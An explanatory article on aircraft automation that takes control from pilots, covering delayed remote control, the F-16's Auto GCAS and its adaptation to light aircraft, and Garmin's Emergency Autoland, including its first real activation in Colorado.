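In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, Tabassum and Bai (2021) studied a remotely piloted aircraft that meets another aircraft while its radio link has a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. The onboard avoidance system can act at once, but its manoeuvre may differ from the one the pilot wants. Their software therefore estimates how long the aircraft can safely wait for the pilot.

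It calculates these waiting times in advance for many combinations of distance, speed, height and heading, using a model of how the other aircraft might turn or climb. Most are between 5 and 10 seconds, with shorter times when the aircraft meet head-on. During the flight, the software waits if it has at least four seconds and predicts no loss of safe separation. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over.

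When a late command arrives, the software first checks whether it is still safe. If so, the aircraft follows it. If not, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre close to what the pilot meant. It first tries the same direction, such as a sharper turn to the left, and then the same plane, so that a left turn might become a right turn but not a climb. If neither works, it accepts any safe manoeuvre. Tabassum and Bai call this blending, but it does not average anything, so it avoids the problem at the tree.

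A model replaced the human pilot in 10,000 simulated encounters. With varying delays, waiting reduced transfers of control to the onboard system by 88 percent, and the aircraft received 16 percent more pilot commands. When a late command was unsafe, the software found a safe manoeuvre in the pilot's chosen direction 84 percent of the time. Waiting caused no near mid-air collisions.

The effect on smaller losses of separation is less clear. According to the text, these encounters were fewest with waiting and most common without it, but the table of risks gives a slightly higher probability with waiting, at 2.81 in ten million per flight hour against 2.36 without it. These figures also can't be used as real accident risks, because Tabassum and Bai divided a probability by the total number of hours simulated. Running twice as many simulations would have halved the result. The figures can show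 only that the two arrangements were roughly similar.

The simulations therefore support waiting as a way to keep the pilot involved, but they show no clear gain in safety. Waiting is worthwhile when the pilot has information the aircraft lacks, such as an instruction from air traffic control.

With full automation, the remote supervisor sends goals such as a new destination, and a delay of several seconds rarely matters. It does matter when the supervisor must approve a landing from 50 feet, because a five-second round trip would use half of the ten seconds available. The aircraft should therefore request approval earlier or hover until the answer arrives.

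## Avoiding takeovers that the pilot did not need

A pilot may switch off a machine that keeps taking control when there is no danger. Designers can prevent most unneeded takeovers by making the machine wait longer, but this leaves less room for the recovery and causes more missed takeovers. Auto GCAS has the longest record of taking control from capable pilots. The US Air Force began using it on the F-16 fighter in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy will begin installing it on the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

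### One takeover in an F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot pulled more than 8 g in a turn in an F-16, which made his body feel over eight times its normal weight. Blood drained from his brain and he lost consciousness. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the aircraft fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called over the radio for him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

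Auto GCAS works through these steps:

1. The software takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and looks up the ground around and ahead of it in a terrain database stored on board.
2. It predicts where the aircraft is going and whether a recovery would still clear the terrain, by the kind of calculation that run-time assurance uses.
3. As the margin shrinks, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other. They meet when a takeover is due.
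4. If the pilot has not acted, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level. It has to do this first, because pulling up while upside down would steer it into the ground.
5. It pulls up at 5 g.
6. Once its path is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). From his cockpit, the instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. He found out after landing, when they watched the head-up display recording.

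### Why preventing collisions comes last

The developers ranked their aims in a fixed order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, practise air combat and fly in close formation without a takeover. Some accounts word this as "do not impede".
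3. **Prevent collisions.**

Ranking collision prevention last can prevent more collisions, because F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. Suppose a cautious version could prevent every collision with the ground, but its early takeovers annoyed pilots so much that it was off on one in ten of the flights that would otherwise crash. It would prevent 90 percent of collisions. A version that took over later and missed 2 percent, but that nobody turned off, would prevent 98 percent. The real difference could be larger, because pilots are most likely to turn the system off for low flying, when they need it most.

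*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers measured when pilots themselves would pull up, to find out how late the takeover had to be. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and began a recovery by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used the time left before impact to judge whether alerts were unneeded, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground.

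The tests gave the developers a window for the takeover. It starts when pilots would no longer consider a takeover premature and ends when the hardest permitted recovery would barely clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call its length the "nuisance budget". The second priority sets the start of the window, and the first affects its end because a recovery that respects the aircraft's limits needs more room than one that ignores them. The system has to prevent collisions in the time that remains, so it takes over at almost the last moment.

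Pilots accept a takeover this late only if the recovery is forceful. A gentle recovery would have to begin earlier, while the pilot still had time to act. Lyons and colleagues found that one equation could approximate the acceptable timing for every type of aircraft, because the room needed for recovery already reflects differences in performance.

The Air Force Research Laboratory finished testing in the autumn of 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. This is strong evidence that the recovery works once triggered. Flights in ordinary service, where pilots are not trying to provoke a takeover, are a better test of how often the system takes over unnecessarily.

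### The record since 2014

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those deaths, according to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The 98 percent is an estimate from past accidents, not from the system's record in service, and Lyons and colleagues describe it as the designers' goal.

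The sources disagree about the share of aircraft lost this way. Lockheed Martin and Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) both give 26 percent, while an AFRL article gives roughly half of F-16 losses. None of them gives the years covered, and the lower figure may include other types of aircraft.

In December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported these figures and plans to install the system on Israeli F-16s. Some other counts are lower. In September 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported the fourth confirmed save.

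| Source | Date of the count | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and Jackman | 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| AFRL, news article | After a save in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL, technology page | Undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin, product page | Undated | 12 | 13 |
| NEWSru.co.il | 2 December 2026 | 12 | At least 13 |

The differences are consistent with the pages having been written at different times. Lockheed Martin's page lists one more aircraft and one more pilot than AFRL's technology page, which lists one more of each than AFRL's news article. All three list one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one save involved a two-seat F-16. Lockheed Martin's page still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan, although its count is higher than AFRL's from after July 2020, so someone probably updated the count without revising the rest of the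 page. Galaor's figures match Lockheed Martin's, so they may not be a new count.

In 2016 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, and it has already saved more. However, none of these sources reports how many aircraft hit the ground with the system switched on and working, and the number of saves alone is not enough to calculate how often it fails.

Missing data had already delayed the system once. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence and found that the study he had received listed accidents but not the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated.

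In 2001 Major Aaron George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their jet, which did not have Auto GCAS, flew into the ground. A test squadron commander quoted by Air Force Reserve Command said the system could have saved them. The Air Force first installed it on the newer Block 40 and 50 versions of the F-16, so older versions went without it for years.

It also does not look for other aircraft. Collisions in the air account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, or one aircraft a year on average, according to AFRL. A successor that covers both dangers passed flight tests in 2017. When AFRL published its article, the Air Force still could not put the successor into service because it lacked a data link between aircraft that was secure and fast enough.

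### What made pilots trust it

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to Auto GCAS even though it could save their lives, according to Air Force slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021) from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. Lyons and colleagues studied how that resistance changed among 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. They surveyed the pilots online, then interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes each and looked for common themes in the interviews.

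The pilots came to trust the system mainly because it rarely took control unnecessarily. They did not want a machine to interfere with a mission, and they accepted it much more readily once they stopped worrying that it would. They also trusted it more after seeing it work reliably in tests, and because the chevrons let them anticipate a takeover. They liked the recovery because it resembled what they had learned in training.

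In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons contrasted Auto GCAS with the animated paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens. The paper clip annoyed people because it got in their way and had no "shared intent" with them. Auto GCAS usually avoids that problem because it takes over only to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, which the pilot also wants.

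These results are limited because the test pilots had extensive experience with the system and several of the researchers worked for organisations that had developed it. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers' side and attributed part of the system's success to how well the engineers' culture fit that of the test pilots. Manufacturers of light aircraft would find that fit hard to reproduce, because their customers have no part in development.

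For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in operational squadrons about how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it and what stories they had heard about it. In the first year of the study, pilots generally received the system well. An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots linked their trust to the situation, to human factors and to what they had learned about the system.

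Known saves probably helped pilots trust the system, but they can't explain the test pilots' trust. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* dates that research to 2012–2014, and the system entered service only in September 2014. The test pilots had been able to try it themselves. Most squadron pilots never experience a save, so a recording of one may be the best evidence they have that the system can act when needed. Recordings don't show how often it interferes, but pilots learn that from their own flights and from each other.

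Too much trust is also a risk. Pilots who believe that Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively, and could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. Lyons and colleagues raised this as a possibility but did not report that it had happened. The system's expected benefit depends on pilots flying as they did before they had it.

### Adapting the system to light aircraft

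*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) sets out how a manufacturer could certify such a system for light aeroplanes with one piston engine and a maximum weight of 6,000 pounds. The FAA sponsored this July 2024 roadmap, but it is not FAA policy. The team, which included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, connected NASA software to a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. On 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, the combined system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

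Automatic recoveries are weaker in light aircraft than in the F-16 because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. Level flight already takes 1 g, so a 2 g pull leaves only 1 g to stop a descent, compared with 4 g in the F-16's recovery. At the same rate of descent, the light aircraft needs about four times as much height. For a descent of 6,000 feet per minute, that is about 155 feet instead of 39, not counting the height lost while the aircraft rolls level and builds up the pull. Light aircraft fly more slowly, which makes up for some of the difference. LeClair and colleagues found that a system that can choose among several escape routes may need much less g than they had expected, because it can turn away from a hill that it could not climb over.

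One estimate from limited flight tests is that a takeover is acceptable with 4 to 10 seconds left if the pilot is unaware of the danger and disoriented. The rules for airliners' collision warnings assume that a pilot takes five seconds to respond. A light-aircraft pilot who needs that long could not avoid a hill four seconds away, but an alert pilot with ten seconds left may already be planning to turn. The takeover therefore has to start early enough that some pilots will find it unnecessary.

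**Warnings that come too early.** Many aircraft already carry terrain warning systems, and pilots often ignore or disable those that give too many unneeded alerts. In cruise, the industry standard requires a warning while the aircraft still has 200 feet of height to spare, beyond what it will lose during three seconds of pilot reaction and the pull-up. Because the 200 feet is fixed, the warning comes earlier when the aircraft descends slowly. Leaving aside the pull-up, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute needs a warning nine seconds before it would hit the ground, while one descending at 250 feet per minute needs it 51 seconds before.

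The standard also limits how early a warning may come, but the limit is loose. LeClair and colleagues calculated that it allows a warning 31.5 seconds before impact in a cruise descent at 2,000 feet per minute. Test pilots judged some of the experimental system's takeovers unnecessary, although they all met this limit. Pilots might therefore turn off a system that was designed only to meet the standard.

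**Poorer sensors and maps.** Nearly all the serious deficiencies first found in military versions came from inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data. A light aircraft depends on the same kind of data and rarely has a radar altimeter to check its height. LeClair and colleagues want the system to go into standby and alert the pilot when its position, altitude or airspeed data become too unreliable. This prevents false takeovers, but the system also misses necessary ones, and those misses matter most in cloud.

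**Routine flight close to the ground.** Light aircraft often fly close to the ground to land, so the system should let pilots fly freely down to 500 feet above the ground in cruise and 250 feet near airports. If it takes control, it should keep the aircraft at least 200 feet above the ground in cruise and 100 feet near airports. Some autopilots cannot yet be used for this because their flight manuals prohibit using them that low. For example, one Garmin autopilot in a Piper Cherokee may not be used below 800 feet except on approach, so the manufacturer would have to obtain an exception for emergencies.

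LeClair and colleagues suggest strongly suppressing takeovers during takeoff and landing, when a false one would be most dangerous. They also make protection against buildings and masts optional because it could cause many unneeded takeovers. This compromise is sensible for a light aircraft cruising over mountains, but an air taxi that lands between buildings would lose much of the protection it needs.

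**After the recovery.** On the F-16 and F-35, the automatic system disengages at the end of the recovery so that the pilot can resume the mission. A light-aircraft pilot may still be confused at that point, so handing back control immediately could lead to a second takeover. LeClair and colleagues recommend that the autopilot keep climbing on the heading that cleared the terrain until the pilot takes over. They reject levelling off because the same hill may still be ahead. However, a long climb can carry the aircraft into cloud. They raise this danger as an argument against another option, but it also applies to their own recommendation.

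### How often may it be wrong?

LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unneeded takeover: those that come too early even though the system is working as designed, and those caused by a fault, such as a database that includes a hill that does not exist. They propose a different limit for each kind, and a third for takeovers that fail to prevent the crash.

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
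| Unneeded takeover with the system working as designed | One in 1,000 flight hours in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; up to one in 10 hours when flying continuously at the lowest heights the system should allow |
| Faulty takeover that creates a risk of collision | One in 100,000 flight hours in cruise; one in 10,000 near airports |
| Takeover that fails to clear the terrain | One in 1,000 |

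LeClair and colleagues express the last limit in one place as a rate per flight hour, but their reasoning is about the chance of failure once a crash is close. Only the second meaning works as a measure of protection. In the baseline year they cite, private and other non-airline flying in the United States had 0.98 fatal accidents from all causes per 100,000 hours. One failed recovery in every 1,000 hours would mean a crash rate about 100 times as high.

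The limits for faulty takeovers also depend heavily on the pilot. Under them, the system could create a risk of collision in cruise about as often as all fatal accidents now occur, and ten times as often near airports. Most of these events would end safely if the pilot recognised the fault and overrode the system. If one in ten cruise events ended in a fatal crash, the system would add about one fatal accident per million hours, or a tenth of the current rate. In cloud, the pilot would first have to check other instruments to tell whether the hill was real. Someone who cannot fly would have little chance of recognising the fault or overriding the system.

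LeClair and colleagues judge the overall effect with a *risk ratio*, a measure borrowed from systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. It is the number of crashes that happen with the system divided by the number that would happen without it, so a ratio below 1 means fewer crashes. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. If 10 still crash in situations it does not cover, 5 crash despite a takeover, and faulty takeovers cause 3 new crashes, the ratio is 18/100, or 0.18. Unneeded takeovers that end harmlessly do not affect the ratio, so a system that makes many of them could do well in simulations, where it is always on, and much worse in use if pilots disable it.

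The 61.3 hours of test flights were far too few to show that the system can meet any of the limits for cruise. To find the rarest faults, LeClair and colleagues propose large numbers of simulated flights with randomly varied conditions, since neither flight tests nor simulator sessions would be enough.

Terrain displays may also leave fewer accidents for a takeover system to prevent. Viola (2026) told a US Senate aviation subcommittee in June that these displays had cut the rate of fatal accidents from flying into the ground in light aircraft by about 80 percent, and that the FAA had not needed to require them. There is still a case for takeover, because a display cannot help an unconscious pilot. But if displays prevent most of these accidents without reducing the takeover system's own faults, faulty takeovers would have to be correspondingly rarer for the system to be worth installing.

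### When an earlier takeover makes sense

The F-16 is a good model for aircraft whose pilots are skilled, fly near the limits on purpose and can turn the system off. A light-aircraft pilot may accept an earlier takeover. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, only two of the 13 pilots spoke from experience of light aircraft. Both thought light-aircraft pilots would be more open to help when disoriented. One said that recovery in a light aircraft has to begin early and be done right because the pilot cannot eject. Two opinions are weak evidence, but they suggest that manufacturers should measure when light-aircraft pilots would pull up, rather than copy the fighter pilots' timing.

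In a simplified air taxi flown by someone with little training, the takeover could trigger earlier still. This person has no reason to fly close to a hillside, so an unneeded takeover causes little more than a detour. A faulty takeover is much more serious than for a trained pilot, because the person may not recognise it or know how to respond. The designer should therefore accept more early takeovers and put more effort into independent sensors and accurate maps.

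With full automation, nobody on board can lose patience with the safety monitor and turn it off, but unneeded recoveries still delay passengers and use battery power. An operator that loses money on each diversion has a reason to narrow the safety margin. The regulator would need to approve any such change, since there is no pilot to notice if recoveries start happening too late.

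## Taking over when the pilot cannot fly

Auto GCAS acted on the F-16's distance to the ground, so it did not have to detect that the student was unconscious. It could also return control within seconds. If a pilot has died or had a stroke, an automatic system has to keep control until the aircraft has stopped on a runway. It also has to act when no terrain is near, because an aircraft on autopilot can fly level with nobody conscious until its fuel runs out.

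In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours, and everyone on board died when it crashed in South Dakota. The Air Current reports that this accident inspired Emergency Autoland, a system from the US avionics maker Garmin that lands an aircraft without a pilot's help. Four people died in a similar accident in 2023, when the pilot of a Cessna Citation probably lost consciousness from lack of oxygen while the autopilot kept flying, according to AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash*.

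### Detecting incapacity

Ordinary aircraft instruments cannot measure consciousness, so the computer has to infer it from whether the pilot touches the controls, answers prompts and keeps the aircraft steady. Each of these signs can be misleading.

In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 had a seizure over Spain while the captain was in the toilet. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval* summarises the Spanish investigators' report. The co-pilot moved involuntarily for 46 seconds, switching off one of the flight control computers, changing the weather radar's mode and pushing a rudder pedal with a force of up to 488 newtons, about the weight of 50 kilograms. The autopilot corrected the resulting bank and kept the aircraft on course. The captain got back to his seat about ten minutes after the seizure began.

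A system that checked only for inactivity would have mistaken the co-pilot's movements for flying. It can also wrongly judge a healthy pilot incapacitated when there is nothing to do for half an hour in cruise. Asking the pilot to respond is a better test than waiting for movement, though a pilot short of oxygen may still press a button without being fit to fly.

### Three ways to start Autoland

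| Start | What triggers it | What happens before Autoland flies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Button | A pilot or passenger presses it | A delay of up to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft |
| Lack of pilot interaction | The pilot touches nothing for a long time, or does not correct unsteady flight | Prompts or automatic levelling, then time to cancel |
| Sustained emergency descent | The cabin loses pressure and the pilot does not cancel the descent | The aircraft turns and descends, then allows time to cancel |

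The delays come from *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a UK Civil Aviation Authority safety notice that reports a two-minute window for cancelling an automatic start.

On the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, a message appears if nobody has used a Garmin control for 20 minutes. According to King Air magazine, the message turns amber with a chime after another minute, then red 30 seconds later, when the Autoland sequence begins. If the two minutes for cancelling are added to this, a pilot who collapses just after using a control could go undetected for more than 23 minutes. That delay may be acceptable in cruise with hours of fuel left, but it is far too long if the pilot collapses on approach, when a passenger would have to press the Autoland button.

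Unsteady flight can trigger the system sooner. According to AOPA's *Hands off*, envelope protection first nudges the controls. If the pilot keeps resisting, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot then leaves the levelling mode on long enough, Autoland starts.

If the cabin loses pressure, Garmin's emergency descent mode by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, though aircraft manufacturers can change both settings. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* states that the system then checks whether the pilot responds, and Autoland starts if the pilot does not.

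### From takeover to engine shutdown

Once Autoland has control, it works through these steps:

1. It sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcasts a mayday call. It also alerts Garmin by satellite.
2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft.
3. It chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of its fuel if that is shorter. It weighs the runway's length, the wind, the weather and whether the airport has a control tower. The airport must have a published satellite-navigation approach, and the system is unlikely to choose one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.
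4. It flies there around terrain and bad weather, broadcasting its destination, runway and expected landing time. It can circle to lose height.
5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, follows the approach, and uses a radio altimeter to time the flare, in which the nose rises just before touchdown.
6. It brakes along the centreline, stops on the runway and, on most types, shuts down the engines.

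Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, and it does not follow instructions from controllers or the collision-avoidance system. It may land in the opposite direction to other traffic. It will not abandon the landing if the runway is blocked, and older versions of the software can choose a closed runway. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight until the signal returns. The design therefore depends on controllers and other pilots keeping out of its way, which is reasonable for a rare emergency that everyone can hear on the radio.

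According to Garmin, a pilot can override Autoland at any time with one press of the autopilot key or the red disconnect button on the control yoke. The display then shows that the system is off. If no one overrides it, Autoland keeps control until the engines stop.

### What the passenger has to do

The passenger only has to press the button. It is on the ceiling between the front seats in Cirrus aircraft and at the top of the instrument panel in the Piper M600, according to *Emergency Autoland*, a page by EASA, Europe's aviation regulator. The Epic E1000 AX, certified in 2026, has several buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). The extra buttons help if the only passenger is in the back or cannot reach past the pilot's body.

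After someone presses the button, the screens replace the pilot's instruments with simple information for passengers, including a map of the route, and a voice announces each manoeuvre. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* lists instructions to keep hands and feet away from the controls and to prepare for landing. Passengers are also shown how to use the radio if they want to, and how to open the door after the aircraft has stopped, according to AVweb's *Garmin Announces Emergency Autoland*.

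Passengers do not have to choose an airport, talk to a controller, steer, set the flaps or brake. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that one of the biggest worries was frantic passengers doing things they should not, so the radio touchscreen keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. If a passenger presses that button by mistake, it cancels the landing, just as it would for a pilot. Nobody is then able to fly the aircraft, so the screen shows how to restart Autoland.

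### Colorado, 20 December 2025

The first real activation of Autoland was on N479BR, a King Air B200 built in 1984. The company Blackhawk had installed the system in February 2025. Two pilots took off from Aspen at 1:43 p.m. to reposition the aircraft, with no passengers. At 23,000 feet it rapidly lost cabin pressure, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically.

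Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show that the aircraft turned northeast and descended to 18,000 feet, where it remained at 2:05 p.m., over high ground about 25 nautical miles from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. About five minutes later, a synthetic voice on the airport's tower frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and said the aircraft would land on runway 30R in 19 minutes. According to FlightGlobal, the King Air circled down and landed at about 2:20, only ten minutes after the message, so either the system's estimate was poor or one of the reported times is wrong.

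The operator said both pilots were conscious throughout and had decided to leave the system on. Tower controllers could not know this. They treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me" and stopped other traffic. After the landing, they expected the airport to stay closed for 30 to 60 minutes. A fire crew's video shows two people with bags walking away from the aircraft while its propellers were still turning slowly.

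The pilots had tried to talk. Another pilot, Ryan Barstad, told AIN for *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* that he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. In a recording by the podcaster Max Trescott, one of the King Air's pilots said they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, which explains why the tower did not hear the report. Somebody else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The Civil Aviation Authority had described this limit in a notice 14 months earlier, but as one that applied to passengers.

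Nearly everything known about events in the cockpit comes from the operator. The FAA said it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria, according to a news report reposted in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*. Neither appears to have published findings since. It is therefore still unclear why the cabin lost pressure, whether lack of oxygen affected the pilots, and whether the system prompted them to respond before it began the landing.

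### "Binary (all-or-nothing)"

Buffalo River said its crew left Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" function of Garmin's emergency systems. The company was defending its crew and said the system had worked as expected, but the all-or-nothing function is also a weakness in the design. The pilots had to either accept Autoland's airport, route, radio frequency and announcements or cancel them all. They could not leave Autoland flying the aircraft and tell the tower in their own words that they were conscious.

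Garmin had good reasons to leave intermediate settings out of Autoland. A passenger would not know what to do with them, and each extra mode makes it easier for a pilot to misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation autonomy, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it leaves less room for such mistakes. Her argument is strongest for the flight path, where a half-finished change could send the aircraft into a mountain. But the radio does not steer the aircraft, so Garmin could let a conscious pilot change frequency while Autoland flies.

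Garmin could also change the wording of the messages separately. The mayday call correctly reports that the aircraft has activated an automatic landing system, but the next message reports pilot incapacitation, which the computer has only inferred. "Pilot not responding" would be more accurate, and a control marked "pilot conscious" could change the message without affecting the landing. Controllers should still send an ambulance, because a pilot who presses that control may be wrong about their own condition.

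The safety calculation also changes when the pilot is conscious. Garmin and the regulators certified Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system because they assumed that nobody on board could fly. Straub declined to say which requirements they had relaxed. At a hypothetical rate of one fatal crash per 100 automatic landings, using the system on 100 flights whose only pilot had died would save 99 aircraft that would almost certainly have been lost. If 100 healthy crews used it instead of landing normally, it would probably add a crash.

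The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although pilots may legally depart from such rules in an emergency. The supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing, which a pilot monitoring the approach would need to know.

In *He Says, She Says*, pilot trainers Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the crew's choice not to cancel Autoland. Joe Casey has run thousands of decompression exercises and finds that the best pilots take the controls first and use the automation afterwards. He thinks the crew would have been fine without Autoland, so he does not count the flight as a save. Deanna Casey would probably have cancelled Autoland herself, but she defends the crew's decision, which they made under stress and with an unexplained fault.

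The clear advantage of leaving the system on was that the aircraft would still land if the oxygen supply failed and both pilots passed out. The disadvantage was the time spent at 18,000 feet. With passengers on board and little oxygen for them, the pilots would have had a much stronger reason to cancel and look for a faster way to descend.

### One activation in more than 2,500 aircraft

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded activation in real use. No more appear to have occurred by early December. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that the system is available on more than 15 models and that nearly 250 of the aircraft received it as a retrofit.

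Joe Casey estimated that aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours by December 2025, assuming 150 hours per aircraft per year. On the same assumption, the total had reached roughly half a million by October 2026. Only one automatic landing is known from that time, so unneeded ones must be rare. Much less is known about false activations, because a pilot who cancels one within two minutes has little reason to report it. Garmin described the Colorado flight as the first use "from start-to-finish" in an actual emergency.

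The flight shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, in cloud and over mountains, on a 41-year-old airframe. But one success is not enough to establish how reliable the system is, because a system that fails half the time could easily succeed on its first use. It would take 29 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that Autoland works at least nine times in ten. Today's fleet would need nearly 40 years to reach that number at one activation per half a million hours. That rate is a guess based on one event, but for now the evidence of reliability has to come from Garmin's tests.

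The two parts of the system that depend most on people are also still untested. The King Air's pilots were not incapacitated, so the flight does not show that the system can recognise a pilot who is. Joe Casey points out that nobody has pressed the button in a real emergency. The aircraft's ability to land itself does not show that a frightened passenger would press it.

### Giving control to the passenger instead

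Passengers have sometimes landed aircraft themselves. In 2024, one landed a King Air C90A after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026). But such successes are a poor guide to what most passengers could do. In EenVandaag's *Zelf veilig een vliegtuig landen in noodsituatie?*, the head of the Dutch airline pilots' association called an untrained person's chances of landing a large airliner by hand hopeless. Another pilot estimated that even using the airliner's automatic landing system would take about ten actions. Light aircraft are simpler and land more slowly, but a beginner would still have to control speed, height and direction together close to the ground.

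A passenger deciding whether to press Autoland's button has to judge only whether the pilot is incapacitated. If the passenger is wrong, the pilot can cancel with one press and is only briefly annoyed. If passengers could also override Autoland and take the controls, they would have to judge whether it was flying badly and have the skill to fly better. If they misjudged either Autoland's flying or their own skill, the aircraft would lose the only system that could land it.

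A designer who wants to give untrained people some control should therefore provide a button for a command such as "land soon" and leave the flying to the automatic system. The button is less useful when that system has failed, because the command depends on it. A parachute or an independent landing system would have to cover that case.

### A multirotor with minutes of battery left

Most of Autoland's timings are based on an aeroplane with plenty of fuel. Suppose an electric multirotor has 10 minutes of battery left when its pilot collapses, and needs three of those minutes to descend and land with a small reserve. That leaves seven minutes of cruise. At 25 metres per second, it could reach a landing site up to 10.5 kilometres away if it turned towards it at once.

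| Delay before it diverts | Distance it can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 km |
| 1 minute | 9 km |
| 3 minutes | 6 km |
| 20 minutes | None; the battery is already empty |

Waiting 20 minutes for signs of life would be useless, and even a two-minute window for cancelling would be a serious delay. If the pilot stops steering, the multirotor should prompt them for a response within seconds and fly towards a landing site while it waits. A conscious pilot would lose little, because one press would cancel the diversion.

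A multirotor needs no runway, so it can land in more places, but an airport database does not list them. The operator has to choose emergency sites along the route in advance, and the aircraft has to keep checking which of them it can reach. It should also be able to detect whether people or vehicles are on the site.

Other traffic is a harder problem. Controllers around Denver had about 15 minutes to clear the airspace. An air taxi over a city may be on the ground within four minutes, so it would have to detect and avoid other aircraft itself. In March 2026, Skyryse announced plans for an automatic emergency landing system for aeroplanes and helicopters, but by June it had not set a date for selling it. In AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), the company said that low flight, confined landing areas and complex energy management had made such systems extremely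 difficult for helicopters.

The lower standard of reliability may not carry over either. If the person flying has little training and presses the button whenever the wind picks up or they feel sick, automatic landing becomes part of normal flying and should have to meet the standard for normal flying. A multirotor that can land itself that reliably is already close to full automation.

A fully automated aircraft doesn't need to detect whether anyone on board is conscious, because none of them is flying it. But a passenger can still have a heart attack, and the nearest landing pad may have no ambulance. The aircraft therefore needs a way for someone in the cabin to report the illness, and a supervisor on the ground who can send it to a pad where help is waiting, if it has enough battery to get there.

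## Letting the pilot override the machine

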